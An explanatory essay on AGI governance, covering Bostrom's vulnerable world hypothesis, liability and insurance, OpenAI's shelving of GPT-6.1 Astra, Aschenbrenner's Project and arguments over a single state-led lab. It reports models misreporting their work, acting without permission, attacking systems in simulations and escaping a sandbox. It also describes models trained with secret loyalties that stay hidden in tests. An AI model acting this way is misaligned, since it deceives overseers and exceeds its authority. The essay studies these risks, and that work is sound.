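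Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organizations can produce. But nobody knew beforehand that it would be this hard. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, millions of people could have destroyed a city, including the few who would have wanted to.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and they have no reliable way to settle their most serious disputes with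 each other. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- it makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups;
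- it gives powerful actors a strong reason to do something devastating, such as strike first in a war;
- it tempts a great many people to do a little damage each, which adds up;
- it has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated and well-meaning users overlook.

AGI could fit several of these groups. A published model that guided amateurs through making a deadly virus would belong to the first, and a race between labs resembles the second. Bostrom imagines the Manhattan Project's scientists finding a 1 percent chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere, and needing ten more years to be sure. Fearing a German bomb, they might have gone ahead. The actual scientists correctly calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, but in 1954 American scientists predicted that another bomb would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

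Bostrom's argument is a problem for unregulated development because the usual private remedies take effect after the harm is done. The threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. One lab's caution also does little good if a less careful lab releases the same thing a few months later.

But the hypothesis also supports measures that few critics of the labs want. Bostrom concludes that general protection would take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones monitored by an AI, which would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. Libertarians fear this kind of state power most, and Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about its drawbacks. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable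 in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. States are also the actors most likely to start a devastating war, so giving them more power over AGI may reduce one vulnerability and increase another.

Bostrom offers a milder remedy for biology, which is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. An AI lab that sells access to its model but guards the weights has similar control, because it can notice misuse and cut off the user. No single lab can maintain this control if a rival publishes equally dangerous weights, so a rule that binds all labs would help.

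### Most people at risk have not agreed to it

A lab's customers accept its terms, its staff sign contracts and its investors choose to risk their money, but nobody else consents to its work. This should trouble libertarians in particular, because they object to force.

By the autumn of 2026, critics of unregulated development could cite real incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, described a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign of growing risk. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data and that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organizations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls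 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would forbid almost everything. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and people accept this because the risk to each person is small, most people benefit from cars, and drivers have to follow common rules. Many people will benefit from AI too, but the possible harm is far larger and the labs still choose many of their own rules. Regulation would only partly solve the consent problem, because a majority can outvote a person who objects, and Australians can't vote in American elections.

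In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

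This is strong evidence that Americans do not want the government to leave AI alone, but not that they trust it to handle AI well. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. The questions were also about AI in general, so the answers do not show whether people want licensing, a state project or something else. A libertarian would add that a majority can be wrong and has no right to take away other people's freedom. That objection is reasonable if the issue is what a chatbot is allowed to say, but weaker when the majority is asking not to be exposed to risks that others create.

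The complaint that the labs have unaccountable power is based on the same lack of consent. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards for dangerous models, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. None of these people answer to voters, and someone who is not a customer, employee or shareholder can complain or sue but has no regular way to remove them.

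Defenders of private development usually reply that competition limits each company's power. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this point in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, though they also proposed shared safety standards. Competition gives customers a choice, but it is also why the teams in the race model cut their precautions, so relying on it to restrain power may increase the risk of accidents. A public rule that sets the same minimum safety standard for every lab would preserve competition and reduce the pressure to cut precautions.

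### How far can liability, insurance and certification replace regulation?

Most libertarians accept that people should pay for the damage they do, so they can offer substitutes for a regulator. The first is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not negligent. A court would not need to know what precautions a careful AGI lab would take. The lab, which knows more than any official, would decide which ones were worth the money.

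Liability should work well for harms that are limited and traceable. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can show what happened and the lab can afford to pay. Liability works badly when a stranger misuses published weights, when several models contribute to the damage, or when the harm exceeds the lab's assets, and the worst disasters might leave no working court to hear a claim.

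Courts could partly fix this by charging labs for near misses. Suppose a failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a $10 trillion catastrophe. A court could make the lab pay $10 billion each time the failure happened harmlessly, while the lab still had money. But someone would have to estimate the 1 in 1,000, which is the kind of expert judgment that libertarians do not trust regulators to make. Victims and courts would also have to hear about the near miss, and the delay in telling Australian officials suggests they might not.

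Compulsory insurance covers damages that small labs could not pay themselves. It also gives insurers a reason to inspect labs and charge reckless ones more. Insurers do this well when they have years of claims to study and the losses do not all come at once, as with car accidents. But an AGI catastrophe would be unprecedented and could bankrupt every insurer at once.

Nuclear power faced a similar difficulty in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major reactor accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and backed it with public money. So insurance can cover the ordinary losses from AI, but the state is likely to become involved in covering the largest ones. Compulsory insurance already requires a role for the state, because someone must set the minimum cover and punish labs that go without it.

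Private certification has a better record in some industries. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical goods in the 1890s with support from fire insurers, who wanted honest results because they lost money when wiring failed. A tester could also find out fairly quickly whether a lamp was likely to start a fire. AGI testers do not yet have such reliable tests, and they depend on the labs for access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access but that the pilot program appeared much more restrictive. A lab that can choose its inspectors and limit what they see can avoid scrutiny more easily than a company that must capture a government agency.

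Certification would be more useful if insurers, large customers or courts refused to deal with uncertified labs. Even then, a lab could train a dangerous model for its own use and never ask for a certificate.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

The remaining substitute for regulation is reputation, combined with the good sense of the people in charge. An important test came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had planned to launch it in October.

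OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who headed OpenAI's safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

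The decision was costly for OpenAI, which made it the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. OpenAI acknowledged that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). These decisions are evidence against the view that companies under competitive pressure will always release whatever they have.

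It is still only one case, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers do not want an assistant that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. A model that was pleasant to use but helped strangers make weapons would be a harder test. The delay was also short. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the model's successor, on November 17, seven weeks later.

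The market was not free of government involvement either. In May OpenAI (2026) had published a framework matching its practices to new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI might have made the same choice without government involvement, but this case is not proof that it would have.

Jackson thought OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta were behind and had strong reasons to hurry. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, remained on the market even though the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The customers who threatened to leave were also punishing OpenAI for its caution, when reputational pressure is supposed to encourage caution.

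A reader replied to Jackson that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had created it. This is reasonable as a claim about property, and hardly anyone wants to force a lab to release a model it considers unsafe. But the right to withhold a model does not include a right to release a dangerous one. Withholding a model also does not make it harmless, since the one that escaped its sandbox in August had not been released.

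## Why do some people want the government to build or own AGI?

Rules that bind every lab would address many of the objections to unregulated development while leaving the labs in private hands, but some people want the state to go further. One group expects AGI to become a decisive weapon and wants the US government to take charge of it before China steals it or builds its own. Another wants AGI to serve citizens instead of shareholders, and would give the public a large stake in the AI companies or full ownership of them. Both proposals are called nationalization, but they would lead to very different institutions. The first group would protect the research with guards and security clearances, while some in the second want the models to be open.

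### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known security case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the long essay he published online in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. His argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence will decide wars. A lead of a few months could be enough to win one, and by the early 2030s the existing American arsenal will probably be obsolete. AGI will therefore be a defense project, whoever owns the lab.
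2. A private company cannot protect it. When stealing the weights becomes the top priority of China's spies, a lab will need the intelligence agencies to vet its researchers, monitor them and guard its data centers.
3. No company head should command it. Someone whose AI had replaced most of the lab's staff could overthrow the government without their cooperation. Elected governments control the armed forces, and they should control a stronger weapon too.
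4. Safety will depend on quick decisions under pressure. Competing startups will be tempted to skip precautions, and regulators will be too slow.
5. The winner will have to stop the weapon from spreading to hostile states and terrorists, which only a government can do.

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft would almost justify a government project by itself, because a lab's precautions achieve little once a less careful country has its model. He doubts regulators because he expects the hardest choices to come within weeks. He imagines researchers who get ambiguous safety results and want to delay the next model by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current one. Years of evaluations and standard-setting would not help them decide. He also thinks the country may need to spend part of its lead on safety, which rival labs could do only by agreeing with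 each other. (Whether one project would in fact be safer than several is a separate dispute.)

Aschenbrenner models the last step on two arrangements from the nuclear age. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He wants a similar pact among democracies. Other countries would get an offer like Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. They would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects.

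Aschenbrenner trusts the government with AGI because its checks, including generals who refuse illegal orders, have lasted for centuries. He contrasts them with the labs' special governance structures, which collapsed at the first test. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after about 700 employees threatened to resign. But AI that makes a lab's staff unnecessary could also make generals unnecessary, which would remove their check on the government. For this reason, libertarians start from the same premise but conclude that the state should not have AGI at all.

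### Forecast, recommendation and timetable

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He forecasts that the US government will take charge whether or not people want it to. He expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site. He does not expect hard nationalization, and suggests the labs might instead work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the large cloud companies.

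He wants the government to start a couple of years before the crisis. He also wants it to keep Congress informed, unlike in the Second World War, when even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. In his plan, private companies would develop civilian products once the initial danger had passed, much as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

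Much of the chapter argues that government involvement is necessary, which is different from predicting or recommending it. Aschenbrenner's claim that "we will need the government" could be true even if his forecast fails, because a government might leave the labs alone when it ought to step in. It might also take them over without needing to.

He bases the forecast partly on the COVID-19 pandemic. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had appropriated spending equal to more than 10 percent of national output. This is good evidence that governments can act late and on a huge scale, but not that they will take over an industry, because the United States paid private companies to develop and make its vaccines.

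By December 2026 part of the timetable had come due:

| Aschenbrenner's date | What he expected | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | Scores on a graduate-level science test rose from 60% to 94% |
| 2026–27 | Alarming demonstrations frighten Washington | The government restricted or delayed models from two labs |
| Late 2026–28 | The labs merge and the Project begins | The labs were still competing |
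| 2028–29 | AI rapidly improves AI | Not yet due |
| 2030 | Superintelligence | Not yet due |

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a commentator's scorecard of events up to May 2026, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and electricity were mostly right and his political forecasts mostly wrong. There was no merger, no coalition of democracies and no multitrillion-dollar appropriation. He expected Washington to guard American technology more closely, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more powerful AI chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The nearest thing to the Project was the Genesis Mission, created by a presidential order in November 2025. The order used the language of the Manhattan Project but directed the national laboratories to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI.

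Events moved somewhat closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast in June 2026. The administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the first request of its kind. Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its best models because the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals, though the government soon lifted the restrictions, GMA Network reported. Aschenbrenner was right that Washington would become alarmed, but a government that can delay a release by asking has less reason to take over the lab. His forecast runs until 2028, so it could still come true.

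### The commission and the Gladstone report

In November 2024, five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI in its annual report to Congress. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with private AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Defense Department to give their supplies its highest priority rating. These measures were milder than the program's name suggests, because neither would merge the labs or give the state any shares in them.

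*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a real government AGI project would require. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. The report's security findings are the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that private labs cannot protect their models from spies.

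A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. Staff had reported both, but the company left them unfixed for months, and the researcher did not know whether it had ever repaired them.

Guarding the weights would not be enough. Researchers said that some ideas could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. A senior researcher estimated that well over half the research staff at American frontier labs were born abroad. Many are Chinese citizens, and the Chinese government can threaten their relatives.

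Data centers were also vulnerable to physical attack. A former special forces soldier who toured a large one, worth about $2 billion, thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The head of security there said repairs would take at least six months. Simple add-ons could have blocked the cheapest versions of the attack.

Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out many details, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Their statement that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab rests on the judgment of people with intelligence experience rather than a list of known break-ins. They report that most labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024. Still, the account of the two flaws is specific, and prosecutors have documented at least one theft, by a Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese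 firms.

The findings are better evidence for government help with security than for a government project. Harris and Harris recommend that intelligence agencies brief the labs on threats and that the National Security Agency test their defenses, whether or not a project goes ahead. A government project would not necessarily be secure either. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the background-check records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office.

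Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, some of them government officials, thought the government would run such a project badly from day to day. AI moves too fast, and agencies cannot hire people or commit money quickly enough. Harris and Harris therefore propose a partnership in which the labs do the research and a department, probably the Department of Energy, supervises them and monitors security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

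They divide the cost in a similar way. The largest technology companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of what Congress appropriates each year outside mandatory programs. Private investors would keep paying for better models and would earn a return on any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

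Harris and Harris are more open than Aschenbrenner about the danger of the project itself. They write that the usual checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and they want several officials to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons. The AI safety researchers they interviewed typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10 and 80 percent. A project that beat China could still end in disaster, so they want its leaders to be able to stop it.

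The plan also includes attacks on Chinese AI projects from the first day, because the security experts Harris and Harris consulted did not believe defense alone could work. Harris and Harris accept that this could start an escalating conflict, but reply that China would probably also sabotage a private American lab that came close to superintelligence.

### Public ownership for the public's benefit

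The other argument for state ownership does not depend on competition with China. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth should benefit everyone, according to Thomson Reuters. In a statement from his office, he also objected that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" were determining the technology's future "with no democratic input".

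Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts, and a company with other businesses would hand over half of its AI business only, Broadband Breakfast reported. An independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026).

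Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American a dividend of $1,000 a year, as Tom's Hardware noted. With about 340 million people, that would cost $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent of the fund. Unlike many established companies, AI labs that put all their money into new data centers can't pay out that much. In its early years, the fund might therefore have to sell shares to pay the dividend, and the public would gradually lose its stake.

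Public ownership has a clear attraction as a safety measure because the public, unlike a private lab's present owners, would suffer nearly all of the harm from a disaster while owning only half of the profits. Whether this changes the lab's decisions depends on what the seven commissioners are supposed to do. If their job is to raise the dividend, they will have the same reasons to hurry as any other shareholder. If it is to protect the public, their half of the votes would let them block many decisions, but they would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass their own.

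In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears, and competitors a few months behind give similar models away. If investors gave up on the companies, the government could take them over and divide each in two. The researchers would work in national labs supervised by Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the data centers, much as they supply water and electricity.

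This would be cheaper than buying companies at the height of their value, and less coercive than Sanders's tax. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. But neither company has failed, and the plan gives the public no control while they are succeeding, which is when they would be most likely to build AGI. Schneier and Sanders argue for government AI labs, but they do not want those labs to build AGI. They call replacing people with AGI an "anti-social goal" and would aim for useful, open models instead.

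The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI labs immediately, without compensation. Many readers took his late-October column for a bailout plan, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He had not known that France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. He argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building a machine that could kill everyone or deceiving investors about one. In either case, he considers their owners unfit to control the technology.

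Some of Ackerman's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He says that Anthropic would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because a bill the company drafted would let regulators block models that threatened more harm than that. But a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. Ackerman also hopes to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies, which raises legal questions. He dislikes how closely AI has become tied to the American security state, but confiscation would hand the models to the government that runs that security state.

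### The equity talks of 2026

In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though this did not seem very likely on the current path (Wilkins, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). The remark is striking from the head of a private lab, but Altman gave no reasons in it and did not offer to hand over OpenAI.

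Altman did offer a small stake. OpenAI had first pitched the idea to the government in 2025, and in April 2026 Altman proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he later spoke to Sanders about how their plans overlapped. Trump was interested too, though Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed this to "a dealmaker's eye for profit" rather than populism. His administration already owned 9.9 percent of Intel.

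As of early December, neither the government nor any lab had announced a deal or a formal end to the talks. In June, Trump's advisers were still debating how to hold any shares, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic, according to Semafor. On July 2, the press reported OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake. The same day, a source denied that the administration and Anthropic had discussed a stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*.

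A stake of this size would give the public almost no control, and it would also create a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would own part of a company whose releases it might need to stop. If a new model would raise OpenAI's $852 billion value by a tenth, blocking it would cost a 5 percent owner about $4 billion and a 50 percent owner about $43 billion. Sanders's independent commission would reduce this conflict by keeping the shares away from the officials who review models, but Congress and the president would still answer to voters who expected a dividend.

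### Is a government project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner says the Project is inevitable because AGI will be essential to military power. The same reasoning would have predicted state takeovers of electricity, steel and computing. Armies need all three to fight, yet private companies still produce most of each in the United States, and the armed forces are just one of many customers.

The state can usually protect a military secret by controlling the last steps of production. A rival can buy the electricity, steel and computer chips needed for a stealth bomber, but cannot build one without the designs and the engineers. If AGI is a general input like these, the Pentagon could buy a commercial model, connect it to secret data and weapons on its own guarded computers, and leave the rest of the industry alone. Even nuclear weapons partly fit this pattern, since private companies make components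 for them but are never allowed to possess a finished one, as Situational Awareness acknowledges in a footnote.

This reply works only if a model has limited military use until someone adds the secret parts. That was a fair description in 2024, when Aschenbrenner's own essay mentioned a test of real programming problems on which GPT-4 solved about 2 percent by itself and 14 to 23 percent with another company's software around it. The description is less true of a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which is skilled at attacking computer systems, so anyone who stole it would have much of the weapon. As AI gets better at planning and acting without help, a government can protect less by guarding only the final step.

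But this supports stricter security around the models and doesn't settle who should own the labs. It may also make exclusive control harder. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that states could keep the atomic bomb to themselves because they could control uranium and plutonium, while a thief can copy model weights without limit and methods spread through published papers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 after spending far less than the American leaders. Aschenbrenner would answer that this is a reason to lock the labs down sooner, but it is also a reason to doubt that a national project could keep its lead for long.

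A government takeover might drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable. Schneier and Sanders want to pay them as civil servants and accept that those who dislike this will leave. The main federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. The government could avoid this limit by hiring a contractor to run the lab, as it does at Los Alamos, but then it would have to defend the high salaries that Schneier and Sanders object to.

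Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to join a secret project, even in a remote place, because those researchers see superintelligence as a calling. Security rules might keep more people out of the project than low pay would. A ban on foreign citizens would exclude a large share of the researchers at American labs, and those who went home could take their knowledge to a rival. Harris and Harris want faster background checks and wider use of an existing program that gives foreigners limited access to secret work at the national laboratories. They accept that the project would still have to turn away some of the most capable people in the field.

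## Would one state-led project be safer than several private ones?

Merging the frontier labs into one government project would end the competition between them and put the most capable models under one security system. It would also give a few people control of the strongest AI in the country, and it might frighten other states into attacking it. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine these effects separately. Forethought, which researches how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, updated the analysis in March 2025.

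Hadshar and Davidson define centralization as merging all the Western AGI projects or closing all but one, and they treat "Western" as roughly equivalent to American. They compare this mainly with several labs under regulation. A state project therefore has to be safer than a regulated industry, which is a harder test than comparison with an unregulated one.

### Racing at home and racing with China

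A single Western project would have no Western rivals pressuring it to skimp on safety. Hadshar and Davidson accept that merging the labs would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several labs without merging them. Competition can also improve safety by giving labs a reason to look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

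The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all American computing power in one project would speed up the work and might give the United States a longer lead. This could make the race less intense, because a country that is far ahead can slow down later without being overtaken. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first becomes able to threaten humanity's survival.

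But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced and would try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, though their best guess is that the race would intensify.

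The race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how much depends on China's reaction. With five teams, moderate enmity (0.5) and everyone's capability known, the model gives a 67 percent risk of disaster. With two teams and the highest enmity (1), the risk is also 67 percent. A merger that left one American and one Chinese project might therefore not reduce the risk if each feared the other more than the labs had feared their competitors.

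### Is one project easier to protect from thieves?

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have a larger budget than any one lab and direct help from the intelligence agencies. But it would be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack it harder and sooner, before its defenses were ready. If the government funded it heavily, the project might employ more people and occupy more buildings than the labs it replaced, which would give spies more ways in.

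Hadshar and Davidson do not think these effects clearly favor either side. They expect a merger to make models harder for everyone to steal, but also to give China, one of the most capable thieves, more reason to try. So a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists than from China. They also believe the government could protect several labs or require them to meet a high security standard.

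Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, since a thief needs to succeed just once. Suppose China has a 50 percent chance of stealing the model from a central project. Three separate labs with equally good models would be as safe as that only if China's chance at each one were about 21 percent or less:

1 − (1 − 0.21)³ ≈ 0.5

This assumes that a thief's chance of success at one lab is independent of success at the others. If the same method of attack works at all of them or none, having three labs adds less risk. Theft from a lab that is well behind the leader also does less damage. Still, the critics have a good point, because several labs can balance each other's power only if their models are about equally good, and then each lab is worth stealing from.

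The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If each AGI project has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its model, the chance of at least one such failure is 5 percent with one project and 23 percent with five. Supporters of several projects can answer that more teams also means more attempts to find a reliable method of control. One lab's success could help the others if it shared the method, or if its well-behaved AI could defend people against a badly behaved one. Sharing the method would require commercial rivals to give away valuable research, and protecting people this way would require defense to be about as easy as attack.

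### How AGI could make a coup easier

Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that merging the projects would concentrate power, although they do not know by how much. A merger would remove the competitors who have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also reduce other people's access to advanced AI, because a monopoly can keep its best models for itself without losing customers to competitors. And a single project would be closer to the government, because the president can give more attention to one project than to five.

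*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could help someone seize power.

Libertarians point to one danger, which is that machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. This danger is greatest if developers build the machines to obey one person instead of the law.

Another risk is secret loyalty. Someone who controls a model's training might give it a hidden tendency to serve that person or a small group. The model could behave normally in every test, be deployed across the army and the civil service, and act on its loyalty only when an opportunity arose. A subtler version would give officials advice that slightly favored the group. If the model helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

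The third is exclusive access. A small group might have a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and run thousands of copies of it at once. The group's opponents would have no comparable AI to warn or defend them.

Merging the private projects into one would make it easier to gain exclusive access to advanced AI, because no other Western project would have similar abilities. It would also make secret loyalties in AI systems easier to hide, since fewer independent experts could detect them. It would have less effect on whether obedient machines could replace soldiers, because an army can buy those machines from a private company too. But having several labs means more leaders who might be tempted to attempt a coup, and fierce competition gives each an excuse for moving too fast to install proper checks.

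Supporters of a state project, such as Aschenbrenner, argue that constitutional government restrains power much better than a company board does. Congress controls the money, courts can block illegal orders, and voters can remove a government. This argument is persuasive as long as the AI is weak enough for people to enforce a court order against whoever controls it.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argue that the comparison no longer holds once the project succeeds, because an AI able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Democracy would then depend on those people's goodwill. An AI that refused illegal orders, as soldiers should, might preserve some restraint. But designing one takes political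 and ethical work as well as engineering, and a rushed, secret project would leave little time for that work.

This reasoning applies equally to a private company with such an AI, so it does not show that a board is a better guardian than a government. It does suggest that neither should be the only one to have such an AI. Several labs might not stay balanced either, because one could pull far ahead by using AI to improve its own AI. Hadshar and Davidson would limit its lead by making it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best one. They would also make it sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method.

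Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because they expect the risks from concentrating power to outweigh the benefits. They say they could easily be wrong, because several labs may be impossible to secure, regulators may fail to slow the race between them, and China may have too few chips to speed up in response.

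Their verdict also depends on how they compare the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent and acknowledge that many people put it higher. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept everything they say about coups and still want one project, if it would slow the race. So the disagreement is partly about facts, such as how China would respond, and partly about whether a dictatorship or an uncontrolled AI is the more pressing danger.

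### Rivals might not wait for the project to finish

Hadshar and Davidson mainly consider how China might speed up its own AI development or steal American technology. Katzke and Futerman conclude that China and Russia might also attack. They assume that the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. People who want the United States to race already make both assumptions.

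For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence must be able to stop a nuclear power from striking back. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might risk a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, using computer attacks or conventional weapons, in the hope that it would not lead to nuclear war. The United States could avoid this danger only in one of three situations:

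- its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case they are not racing and it has no reason to race;
- it can hide its progress, which is unlikely because the project would need so much power, construction and equipment;
- its rivals think they can win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem, because rivals that can't keep up by stealing the research have more reason to attack the project. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build advanced AI, in which states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

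They add that a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, because gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or intervene. But fast improvement would also leave the builders little time to develop new ways of controlling each model, which makes them more likely to lose control of it.

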